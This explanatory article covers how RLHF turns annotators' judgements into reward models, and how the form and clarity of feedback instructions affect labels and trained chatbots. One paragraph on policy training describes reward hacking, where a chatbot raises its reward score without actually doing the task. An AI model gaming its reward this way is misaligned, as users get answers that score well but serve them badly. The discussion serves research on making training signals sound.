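# How the Form and Clarity of Human Feedback Affect Annotators, Reward Models and Trained AI Systems

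## How a human judgement becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, which makes it fluent but does not make it answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had completed only this first stage, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, whose developers had added RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

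The judgements come from annotators, also called labellers, raters or AI trainers. The requester (the laboratory, company or researcher who pays for the work) writes instructions on what annotators should look for. Unclear instructions, or a bonus that favours speed, can change annotators' answers, and every later stage of training builds on those answers.

### From instructions to a trained model

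Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is three sentences long and correct. Answer B fills a page and is warm and well organised, but gives the wrong deadline for returning the money. An annotator who has been told to choose the more helpful answer reads both and picks one.

That choice enters a dataset as a record of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. If several annotators judged the same pair, the requester must first combine their choices, for instance by majority vote. Coyne (2026) counts this as a separate stage in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Developers then use many such records to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number for any question and answer, including answers no person has read. Finally, the chatbot answers new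 questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot straight from the recorded comparisons.

Much of what the annotator thought never reaches the reward model. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic let annotators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, it trained the reward model only on which answer won. The annotators' reasons are lost too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that a reward model trained only on wins and losses may learn to favour longer or more polite responses, because nothing in the data separates those qualities from the ones that decided the choice. Similarly, when an annotator picks answer B for its clear layout,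 the recorded preference also favours the wrong deadline in that answer.

A win is relative in any case. The chosen answer beat one alternative, and both may have been wrong.

### Why laboratories pay for judgement

A computer can check some kinds of work, such as whether a program compiles or a sum is correct. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an excerpt from a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how such automatic checks let models improve at software by trial and error, while financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test. Nobody has written a formula for a good condolence letter, but people can recognise the better of two letters far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert treats this gap in difficulty as one of the main reasons the method works.

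The people who make these judgements are increasingly specialists. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its recruits include doctors, lawyers and social workers, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies they produce data for. Mercor has also advertised for linguists, astronomers and soccer commentators (Fortune, 2026).

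A laboratory that buys comparisons usually goes through a vendor. The two sides agree on instructions, often a long document full of corner cases and priorities, and the data then arrives in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, the first weeks are partly for working out what the buyer wants, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. A single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI model's judgement of the same pair costs less than a cent. A badly worded instruction is therefore expensive even before a model is trained on the resulting data.

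### From preferences to scores

To turn wins and losses into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The score gap rA − rB is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. If 90% of people prefer A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, and a 99% preference to about 4.6.

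Since the formula contains only the difference between the two scores, adding 100 to both changes nothing. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that this arbitrary shift can differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 0.8 on a legal question and 0.8 on a poem may not mean equal quality. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose the higher-scored answer, not directly how much better it is. A small flaw that everyone notices can therefore produce a wider gap than a serious one that only half the annotators catch.

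Developers fit the scores by minimising the total penalty across all recorded comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. When A scores 2.2 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.1 if the annotator chose A and 2.3 if the annotator chose B. If ten annotators judge one pair and nine choose A, the total penalty for that pair is smallest when A's score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Real datasets seldom have ten judgements on a pair, so the reward model has to estimate preferences from similar comparisons, and its scores depend on annotators' habits across the whole dataset.

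During the chatbot's own training, it writes several answers to the same question and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes the word choices in the better-scoring answers slightly more probable and those in the worse-scoring answers slightly less so, and repeats this over many questions. The algorithm doesn't check whether a high score was deserved, so if the reward model gives extra points for length, answers grow longer. The score only approximates what people want, and optimising for it too hard eventually produces answers that score well but serve people badly. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the chatbot has found a way to raise the score without doing the task. To limit it, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

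### What agreement between annotators shows

Requesters cannot look up the right answer to most comparisons, so they commonly check whether annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement makes the work look better than it is, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 pairs and chance alone would produce 50 agreements, they exceed chance by 30 pairs out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and labelling by coin toss gives 0 on average. The number of agreements expected by chance depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators sort 100 answers into harmful and harmless, and each calls 90 of them harmless, chance alone would produce 82 agreements. Agreement on 80 is then slightly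 worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.1.

A high kappa shows that annotators agree, but not that they are judging the right thing. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) explains the difference with two terms from social science. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Annotators can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way. If everyone who judges the tenant's question takes "helpful" to mean "thorough", they will all choose answer B, kappa will be close to 1, and the dataset will record a unanimous preference for an answer that gives a false deadline.

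Harvey and colleagues base their account on 132 publications and on interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, a sample too small to show how common such shared misreadings are. Several interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but still calculated kappa because outsiders expect to see it. Hardly any researchers make the obvious additional check of giving the same annotator the same item again later. A 2025 count that Harvey and colleagues cite found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported doing so.

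Requesters can also mix in golden questions, which are test items whose answers they have already decided. These catch carelessness but reproduce any mistakes in the requester's own judgement. Low agreement can also be legitimate. Coyne distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' standards or report facts, and who would be expected to agree, from annotators who represent the public. If the question is how offensive a community finds a joke, for example, the range of opinion is part of the result.

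### Two kinds of error and four faults in a request

Random label noise consists of errors with no common direction, such as clicks on the wrong button. These errors weaken the reward signal, but they roughly cancel out over many labels, as a teacher's slips in adding up marks do over a whole class. Systematic errors push labels in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not remove them. An example is a school where every teacher gives neat handwriting a few extra marks. A reward model can learn this kind of bias as though it were part of quality.

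Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. This comparison is useful, but human data still has some bias. The same book lists faults that human preferences pass on to finished models, including a tendency toward long answers and answers that flatter the reader's opinions.

A request to annotators can be vague, emotional, unachievable or incentive-laden, and any of these faults can produce either kind of error. A vague request, such as "choose the better answer", can reasonably be read in several ways. An emotional request expresses anger, alarm or praise instead of giving information about the task. A request is unachievable when annotators lack the knowledge, time or material to make the judgement it asks for. In an incentive-laden request, pay, standing or the threat of rejection encourages annotators to give an answer other than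 their honest one.

The kind of error depends on how annotators respond to a vague instruction or an impossible question. If they each interpret a vague instruction differently, their labels look noisy and kappa falls, but if they all misread it the same way, kappa stays high and the error is systematic. Annotators facing an impossible question may guess at random, or they may all fall back on a shortcut such as trusting the more confident answer. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the label, from impossibility, where the item does not contain enough information. Clearer instructions can fix ambiguity, but the requester has to change or discard an impossible item. Confusing the causes can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated widespread disagreement as the annotators' mistake and refused to pay for the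 work, though disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a problem with the task.

### Where effects show up

Researchers can test whether better instructions help by examining the annotators' judgements, the reward model or the trained model. For the judgements, they can use kappa, scores on golden questions and the time spent on each item. They usually test the reward model on comparisons held back from its training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. This test can't detect systematic errors that the reward model has learned from the annotators, because held-back comparisons from the same annotators contain the same errors. New judges or independent tests can assess the trained model's answers. This evidence matters most to users, but it takes the most resources to gather because each version of the instructions needs its own dataset and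 training run.

Good results at one stage do not guarantee good results at the next. More consistent labels may not change a reward model that already had enough data to average out the noise. If annotators share a slight preference for long answers, it may look harmless in the labels but become obvious after training has rewarded it for thousands of steps.

As of 2026, human judgement enters training by several routes, and comparisons remain the standard one. Some projects also collect critiques. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their choice in writing. An AI judge then used those comments to score new responses to the same prompt, or a reward model learned from the comments across the whole training set. Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria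 that AI graders apply to each answer. Users give feedback during ordinary use by pressing thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers from a chatbot. Developers may train on these reactions or only use them to compare models. Users receive no instructions, so a thumbs down can mean that the answer was false, slow to arrive, or true but unwelcome.

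## Choosing how people give their judgement

Before writing instructions, a requester has to decide how annotators will give their judgement. Annotators can score each answer, choose the better of two, say how much better it is, mark the faulty passages, or explain their verdict in writing. The later forms on this list record more of what the annotator noticed, but they tend to need more annotators per item or more elaborate training methods. In some experiments, the extra detail made no difference to the trained model, or made the reward model worse.

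### Ratings and comparisons

Annotators can rate answers one at a time on a scale. For the public dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024), they scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model learns to predict these scores, and its penalty is the square of its error. If annotators gave an answer a 4, the penalty is 1 for a prediction of 3 and 9 for a prediction of 1.

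A rating means something by itself, so a developer can compare ratings across questions and, for example, drop every answer rated below 3 from a training set. Scores learned from comparisons have no such fixed scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that their best comparison-trained reward model gave scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark.

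Ratings are coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is plainly better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to rate both answers to a prompt and then compare them. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where the helpfulness ratings tied.

Comparisons catch small differences between responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) point out in *Peering Through Preferences* that comparisons also suit requests whose responses are hard to score, such as a request for a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Training uses only which response won, even when both are bad, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators a "neither response is valid" option and left those judgements out of the data. They did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Bansal and colleagues did allow ties, but had to remove the tied pairs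 before training because their training objective could not use a pair without a winner. A requester who allows ties may therefore pay for judgements that training never uses.

The order of the answers may also affect people's judgement. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answer may have been fresher in their minds, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

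Ratings and comparisons can both be cheap to collect. Bansal and colleagues paid crowd workers $18 an hour and collected 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons for about $1,000, or roughly 17 cents a judgement. The price was so far below the dollar or more that laboratories pay for a comparison because the workers were judging short answers to everyday requests.

### Whether the two forms agree

If ratings and comparisons gave the same verdicts, the choice between them would be a matter of convenience. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs, with four workers on every item. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked whether both forms gave the same result. In about 59% of pairs they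 did not. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its results tables show that this is the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI model that judged the same kinds of pairs.)

Most of the disagreements in that figure involve a tie. The two groups picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one form produced a tie and the other a winner, which the researchers counted as a disagreement.

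Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people. The same paper gives a rough baseline for that disagreement. The researchers checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 63% when ties are scored the same way. The two figures pool workers differently, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that changing the form of judgement altered the verdicts about as much as changing the worker did.

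The disagreement between ratings and comparisons may still be systematic. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain a few of their judgements, and concluded that people rating answers reward density, while people comparing them put accuracy first. But in their own worked example, the people comparing preferred the denser answer and the raters marked it down. The evidence is firmer that answers were closer in quality when annotators favoured different ones by rating than by comparing. The ratings in these pairs differed by 1.28 points on average, against 1.58 in pairs where both methods favoured the same answer.

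The researchers also tested whether the form of feedback affects how good a trained system looks. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. When they judged by comparison, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, with ties counting as half. Using the rating-trained model to pick answers raised this by 5.3 percentage points, and using the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5 points with the rating-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained model.

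Bansal and colleagues concluded that each form of evaluation favours the model trained on the same form, and they saw a similar pattern when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. The human evidence supports this only for comparisons. Under ratings, the two models were level, with a difference of 0.7 points over 553 instructions, or about four answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied all the training labels because the human sample was too small. The experiment therefore shows how people evaluate, but it doesn't test training on people's ratings against training on their comparisons.

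*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares reward models trained on ratings with those trained on comparisons, and finds little difference. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. The two kinds of judgement also matched far better than in the earlier experiment, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference. The same people gave both judgements, one straight after the other, which removes differences between people but also encourages annotators to stay consistent with what they have just written.

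This makes the choice between ratings and comparisons less important for a requester than Bansal and colleagues' 59% suggests. Their advice on evaluation is still sound, because a model can look twice as good in one form of test as in another. A developer who has trained on comparisons should also test with ratings.

### Strength of preference

Annotators who compare two responses can also say whether the winner is slightly better, better or much better. This takes one more decision on a pair they have already read. According to Lambert, developers most commonly discard this extra information, as Anthropic did in its early work on Claude.

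*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat model, describes one way to keep it. A margin, m, enters the Bradley-Terry penalty, where σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)):

penalty = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Suppose an annotator calls answer A much better, which sets m at 3, and the reward model currently scores A 2.2 points higher. The penalty is about 0.1 without the margin, so this pair changes the reward model little. Adding the margin raises the penalty to about 1.2, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta's researchers tried margins of up to 1 and up to 3. The margin improved accuracy on clearly different pairs, and the larger margin improved it further but reduced accuracy on similar pairs. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished at larger scale.

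Developers can also estimate preference strength from the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a margin based on the estimated strength for each pair. The margin improved the reward model when the researchers applied it to the whole dataset, but added little on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, where the answers already differed widely.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers an alternative that multiplies the ordinary penalty by the strength:

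penalty = −m × ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the example above this gives about 0.3, the same as counting the comparison three times. A strong preference then carries more weight, but the formula doesn't require any particular gap between the scores. On RewardBench, reward models trained with the plain penalty and with the margin both scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the multiplied penalty scored 92.7%. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons with the multiplied penalty reached 93.7%, so ratings and comparisons seem to provide partly different information.

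The benefit did not clearly carry over to the chatbots. The researchers trained chatbots using direct preference optimisation with each of the three penalties, and these scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. The uncertainty on each score was nearly three points. Switching from one reinforcement learning algorithm to another, with the same reward model, raised the score from 58.6 to 85.0.

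Annotators also find it hard to judge the strength of a preference consistently. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators labelled most pairs, and their agreement was 0.49 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then kept the three closest judgements on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. Also dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.88. These increases came from filtering the data, so they are not evidence that annotators became better at judging strength.

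### Demonstrations, corrections and descriptions

Outside chatbots, people can also show a machine what to do. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six forms of feedback across ten simulated environments, mostly robots learning to walk or run, along with some driving tasks. Besides ratings and comparisons, they used four others:

- A demonstration shows good behaviour from start to finish.
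- A correction replaces a flawed stretch of behaviour with a better one.
- A description assigns a value to a kind of situation, for example "moves like these are good".
- A descriptive preference ranks two such kinds of situation.

Most of these forms of feedback fit existing training objectives. A correction becomes a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original, and a demonstration becomes a comparison in which it is preferred to random behaviour. Descriptions work like ratings. A chatbot developer could likewise record an edited answer as preferred to the original.

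Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, though demonstrations came first in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Averaging the reward models from all six forms matched the best single form on one running task, but did no better than the average form on a walking task.

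All of this feedback came from software, not people. A program calculated the ratings and comparisons from the environment's true reward, and expert agents supplied the demonstrations and corrections. For the descriptions, the program sorted recorded moves into up to 10,000 groups and averaged the true reward within each, which no annotator could do. The added errors were random, so the results cannot show how well each form works when many people share a bias. The experiment does show that the standard training methods can use all six forms, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether they give better information in one form than in another.

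### Marks on parts of an answer

A single verdict on a long answer doesn't show which sentences are right and which are wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that trains language models using feedback that marks the place and type of each error. Annotators read one answer to a factual question, together with passages that contained the facts. They marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any text that was false or impossible to verify. They also noted whether the answer as a whole left out something important.

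Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a particular clause or sentence contained one, so the researchers trained on clauses and sentences. One reward model gives each clause +1 or −1 for relevance, another does the same for the accuracy of each sentence, and a third scores the completeness of the whole answer. Training weights these scores by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. A relevant but false sentence of one clause thus earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The language model receives this penalty at that sentence, so the rest of the answer doesn't obscure it.

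The same annotators also compared answers. Marking one answer to a question took about six minutes and paid $1.65. Comparing four answers to it, which made six pairs, took about as long and paid the same, so comparisons covered four times as many answers for the same price. In an earlier project, a person had needed 15 minutes to write one good answer.

With about 2,800 annotated questions, the completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of held-out pairs, while a reward model trained on overall comparisons predicted the preferred answer in 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These are different tasks, so the gap partly reflects how hard overall preference is to predict. Annotators also agreed more on each type of mark than on the comparisons, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the marks' more concrete definitions.

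Training on the marks reduced the faults that annotators had marked. On 200 test questions, people found the model's answers more complete than those of the comparison-trained model in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors. Comparison training had reduced factual errors too, but it made the model's answers more repetitive and less relevant. The effect on overall quality is less clear. People preferred the model trained on marks in 30.5% of cases and the comparison-trained model in 24.5%, or 61 answers to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

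Marks miss any fault outside the chosen categories, and the requester has to design new categories for each kind of task. The categories also trade off against each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches from the passages and its answers became about three quarters longer. Without the accuracy reward, it answered directly but invented facts. Their evidence on human marks comes from one small model that wrote short answers. A second experiment, on toxic language, used an automatic scorer instead of annotators.

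### How written critiques enter training

A critique can name a fault that nobody listed in advance and explain why it matters, but training needs numbers. The simplest approach is to train a reward model to write critiques the way people do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators explained each preference in writing, and the researchers trained a large model to reproduce an explanation and then name the better answer. Adding the explanations lowered the score on RewardBench to 88.1%, from 90.0% for a model trained only to name the better answer. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that annotators wrote their explanations without a set structure.

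More recent methods put critiques to other uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, turn a critique into marks on the text:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reasons about an answer, writes a critique and lists the good and poor phrases that the critique supports.
2. A smaller reward model learns to write the critique and the list for new answers.
3. Each word or word fragment in a good phrase receives +1, each one in a poor phrase −1, and everything else 0.
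4. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded wording more likely and the penalised wording less so.

*Text2Grad* compares its method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which was given a single score per answer. On 5,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, the method scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the human summary, against 0.262 for PPO. On four programming tests, it solved an average of 66.1% of problems at the first attempt, against 62.5% for PPO. Without the reasoning step, it solved only 59.2%. Labelling more of the text did not help either, and a version that labelled about 70% of it, including many function words, scored only 0.196 on the summaries.

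A model wrote the critiques in the main experiments. One test on the summaries used human feedback instead and scored 0.286, slightly below the 0.291 reached with GPT-4o's critiques. This suggests the method can work with human critiques, but it is weak evidence that they add anything missing from GPT-4o's.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which are language models that critique two answers in writing before naming the better one. Developers usually reward such a model for naming the answer that people preferred, but with only two options it can be right by luck. In one of the paper's examples, a model picks the right answer about the French Revolution because of its structure and calls both answers factually correct, but the human critic found historical errors in the other answer. When the researchers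 compared models' critiques with human ones, they found flawed reasoning behind 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those from a smaller model.

Their method rewards the grader extra for giving the right reasons. The grader receives −1 for a badly formatted reply, 0 for the wrong verdict and 1 for the right one. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the human critique and the grader's, and if they overlap by more than half, a correct verdict earns a bonus. The human critiques come from the HelpSteer3 dataset, but most of the 164,000 training pairs had none. For those pairs, a second model predicts the bonus, and the researchers keep retraining it as the grader's writing changes. Without this second model, when only pairs with human critiques could earn the bonus, the grader did worse than with no bonus at all.

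For a grader with 7 billion parameters, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The researchers then trained two chatbots, one using a grader trained with the bonus and the other using a grader trained without it. When four AI judges compared the two chatbots, the first won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. The bonus made each step of grader training take 26% longer. The measure of overlap has been checked against human labels on only 49 critiques, and GPT-5 mini's version agreed with the labels on 42 of them.

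Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, draw on the same source of human critiques but keep more of their content. Their 60,000 training pairs include 12,000 with critiques written by people. An AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each of these into a list of key points that a sound critique should cover, in effect a rubric for critiques. A second model learns to write such lists for pairs without a human critique. A third then checks the grader's critique against the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The quality score is

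q = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

If a critique matches three points, omits one and misstates one, q is 6/9, or about 0.67. Incorrect points weigh twice as much as missing ones in the denominator, so a grader gains nothing by making confident claims about everything. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 plus a share of q. If the grader chooses the wrong answer in every attempt at a pair, all its rewards are zero and it has nothing to learn from. The method then shows the grader the list and the points it missed, without revealing the preferred answer, and lets it try again.

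Across seven benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter grader trained this way averaged 69.2%, against 65.9% for one rewarded only for correct verdicts. For a 12-billion-parameter grader, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%. Li and colleagues also reran the earlier bonus method on their data and found it about level with verdict-only training, 0.3 points ahead on the smaller grader and 0.2 behind on the larger. The bonus method's advantage may therefore depend on the data or the starting model. Imitating human critiques did poorly again, falling short of verdict-only training for both graders.

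The gains carried over to chatbots. After 100 training steps, a chatbot trained with the larger grader followed 87.1% of prompts correctly on IFEval, a test with instructions that a program can check. Training with the verdict-only grader gave 83.7%, slightly less than before training. Grader accuracy and critique quality both rose when Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 and kept all 60,000 preference labels fixed. This is the best evidence so far that people's written reasons add something to their verdicts. However, automatic tests and AI judges measured these results, so it is still unknown whether users would notice the difference.

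### Matching the form to the task

No published experiment compares all these forms on the same task with the same budget, so the table below gives starting points. Its last column shows how much each one is based on judgements from people.

| Task | Form to try first | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a large collection by a fixed standard | Ratings | Scores keep their meaning from one question to the next | Human ratings |
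| Judging style, tone or creative writing | Comparisons | People can choose a winner where a score is hard to settle | Human comparisons |
| Pairs that range from nearly equal to very unequal | Comparisons with strength | Large differences can count for more | Human judgements; gain seen in the reward model, not clearly in the chatbot |
| Long factual answers with several separate faults | Marks by place and type | Training can penalise the faulty sentence alone | Human marks, on one small model |
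| Training a grader that has to give sound reasons | Critiques on some pairs, plain comparisons on the rest | A limited set of critiques can guide training on many more pairs | Human critiques, processed by AI models |
| Physical skills that are easier to show than to judge | Demonstrations or corrections | Training can treat them as comparisons | Simulation only |

A question from Wu and colleagues about the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere can show what each form of feedback preserves. In this example, a chatbot replies: "Gravity holds the atmosphere in place. Nitrogen is the most common gas in dry air, and oxygen is second. Carbon dioxide is third." The third gas is actually argon. For forms that need a second answer, that answer is "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon, in that order."

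| Form | What the annotator records | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2 out of 5 for helpfulness | The number 2, with no sign of what was wrong |
| Comparison | The rival is better | One win for the rival, which also counts against the correct sentence about nitrogen and oxygen |
| Strength of preference | The rival is much better | The same win, with three times the weight |
| Marks | First sentence irrelevant; last sentence false; argon missing | A relevance penalty on the first sentence, an accuracy penalty on the last, and a lower completeness score |
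| Written critique | "The opening doesn't answer the question, and the third gas is argon, not carbon dioxide." | Two key points that a grader's own critique of this answer should contain |

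## Writing the instructions for annotators

An annotator comparing two answers needs to know what "better" means and who decides. Requesters explain this in the instructions, which may be a single question or a manual of several hundred pages. Before drafting them, a requester has to choose whether annotators should apply the requester's standard, report what they know, or have a say in what counts as better.

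### Whose standard annotators apply

Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. In extension, annotators answer as the requester would if it had time to read everything, and the requester may overrule any label it disagrees with. In evidence, annotators report a fact or a community's opinion that the requester does not know. In authority, annotators represent the people a system affects and help decide how the system should behave. The requester accepts their decision even when it would have chosen differently.

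The instruction "Choose the better answer" fits any of these roles, so annotators have to guess which one they are in. The questions in this table, adapted from Coyne's examples, leave them less to guess.

| What annotators do | Example question | What disagreement means | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the requester's standard | Which answer fits our policy better? | Someone misapplied the policy, or the policy has a gap | Golden questions and agreement |
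| Report a fact | Is this dose correct, as far as you know? | At least one annotator is wrong | Expertise and agreement |
| Report a community's opinion | Would most people here find this joke offensive? | Opinion may really be divided | Whether annotators know or represent the community |
| Decide on the public's behalf | Should the chatbot be allowed to give this answer? | The vote is split | Whether annotators represent the public |

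*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) divides annotation instructions into two kinds. Prescriptive instructions require annotators to apply one standard and put their own views aside, while descriptive instructions call for those views. A social media company needs prescriptive instructions to enforce a content policy, but a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

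The choice between prescriptive and descriptive instructions determines whether disagreement between annotators is a fault. If two annotators label a post differently under prescriptive instructions, the requester needs to fix either their labels or the guidelines. Under descriptive instructions both labels can be right, so kappa is a poor measure of the quality of the work, and the requester will struggle to tell an unusual opinion from a careless mistake. Descriptive projects also need many annotators. Röttger and colleagues mention one that collected judgements from 641 annotators, but on only 15 texts.

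Requesters who don't choose between these roles for their annotators get labels that suit neither purpose, and Coyne finds mixed roles even in well-known projects. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. But they also discussed hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel, which made their judgements less independent. A company can even benefit from this kind of confusion. If it announces that the public decided what its chatbot may say, and then overrules the public's representatives, it appears to share responsibility for a decision it made itself.

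Coyne proposes splitting the work so that experts judge doses, a representative group judges offensiveness, and the company's own standard governs tone. Coyne argues from principle and calls for experiments on how much instructions change the way annotators approach a task.

### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

Röttger and colleagues had already run a small experiment of this kind. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Only the instructions differed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

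| Question | Further guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raw agreement was 74%, but the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67%. Annotators given the short definition did not agree measurably more than those who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question mentions criteria. A requester who adds a one-sentence definition may therefore wrongly believe that annotators share a standard.

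The experiment measured only agreement, and nobody trained a model on the labels, so the result doesn't show that detailed guidelines produce better labels or better systems. It also can't show which part of the guidelines caused the effect. Annotators also need training to learn long guidelines and time to look things up in them. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

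### Steering people towards the training formula

Every reward model depends on an assumption about how people choose. Researchers normally try to make that assumption fit people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tested whether instructions could make people's choices fit the assumption.

The participants judged pairs of drives by a van on a grid, and most drives were three moves long. The van lost one or two points for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep. It gained one point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these values by driving the van themselves before they judged the pairs.

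Two rules for choosing can conflict here. One, called partial return, counts the points collected during the drive. The other, called regret, counts the points the moves lose compared with the best possible route. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination does well by partial return but badly by regret.

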